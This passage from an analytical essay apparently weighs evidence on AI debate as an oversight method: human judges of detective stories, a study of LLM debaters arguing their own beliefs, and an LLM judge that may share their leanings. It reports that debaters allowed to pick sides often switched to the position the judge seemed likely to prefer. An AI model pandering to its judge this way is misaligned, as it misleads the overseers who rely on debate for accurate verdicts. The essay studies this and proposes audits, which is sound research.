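People were also more accurate when the side accusing the guilty suspect spoke first (63% versus 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story, so the two in which the correct side went first may have been easier. The two figures average about 52%, barely above chance, so these judges gained little from hearing both sides. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often thought guilty.

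### When the debaters and the judge share a lean

The debaters may have leanings too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They first asked each model the questions repeatedly and in different wordings, and treated a stable answer as its belief. All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The questions have no agreed answers, so these win rates don't measure accuracy.

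Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. If so, that would help the judge on questions where the debaters' beliefs are true. But on a contested question where both debaters lean towards side A, whichever one argues for A would be more persuasive in every debate.

If the debaters lean towards side A, a judge who also leans towards A makes the bias worse. Suppose the debaters' lean alone would give A 60% of otherwise even debates, and the judge's lean alone would do the same. If the two effects add on the log-odds scale, A would win 69%. A judge with an equally strong lean towards B would bring A back to 50%. An operator should therefore choose judges whose measured leanings differ from the debaters'.

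Alternatively, the debaters might have won with their own positions because the judge already agreed, not because they argued better. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, an LLM that may share many of the debaters' opinions, and the researchers did not measure its beliefs. It picked the same answer to a question in about 85% of repeated debates, even with different debaters. A second model, GPT-5, also rated the debaters' arguments against their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant than their arguments for them. If the judge's opinions explain the wins, the experiment is weaker evidence about honesty and better evidence of how hard it is for a debate to change a judge's mind.

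When the models could choose their side and received a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to prefer. A biased judge who lets debaters choose could therefore hear the neglected side only from a debater who didn't want to argue for it. Assigning the sides and having each debater argue both, as the researchers did in some debates, prevents debaters from choosing the popular side, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the debaters share.

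### From factual puzzles to disputes of value

The case for optimism rests mainly on the COVID-19 experiment, in which people with opposed beliefs improved by the same amount. It is the only one of these experiments with human judges from rival camps on the subject they were judging. It is evidence that debate works better than a single adviser who may well be arguing for a falsehood, but it can't show that debate corrects a judge's lean. The sceptical case is also incomplete. The confirmation-bias experiments tested much weaker methods than a full debate, and the detective stories show that rhetoric can sway people who have no loyalty to either suspect. Committed partisans might resist the other side's rhetoric and be more easily taken in by their own side's.

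None of the experiments with human judges tested a dispute about values. A debate over the minimum wage can narrow to whether an increase reduced employment in a particular city, and a judge from either side might accept good evidence on that. It can also narrow to how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. The theory relies on there being a correct verdict, and this second question has none, so the judge's values decide the outcome. Settling every fact would also not have ended the disagreement over removing false headlines in the survey by Appel and colleagues.

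Trained reviewers can supply reference labels for whether a post breaks a written rule, so an auditor could use such posts to test debate. The auditor could hold each debate twice, swapping only the party names, before judges from both camps. If judges then wrongly flag fewer harmless posts and miss fewer violations, whichever party the post attacks, debate has improved their judgement. If the gap in error rates between the parties also shrinks, debate has reduced their bias toward one party.
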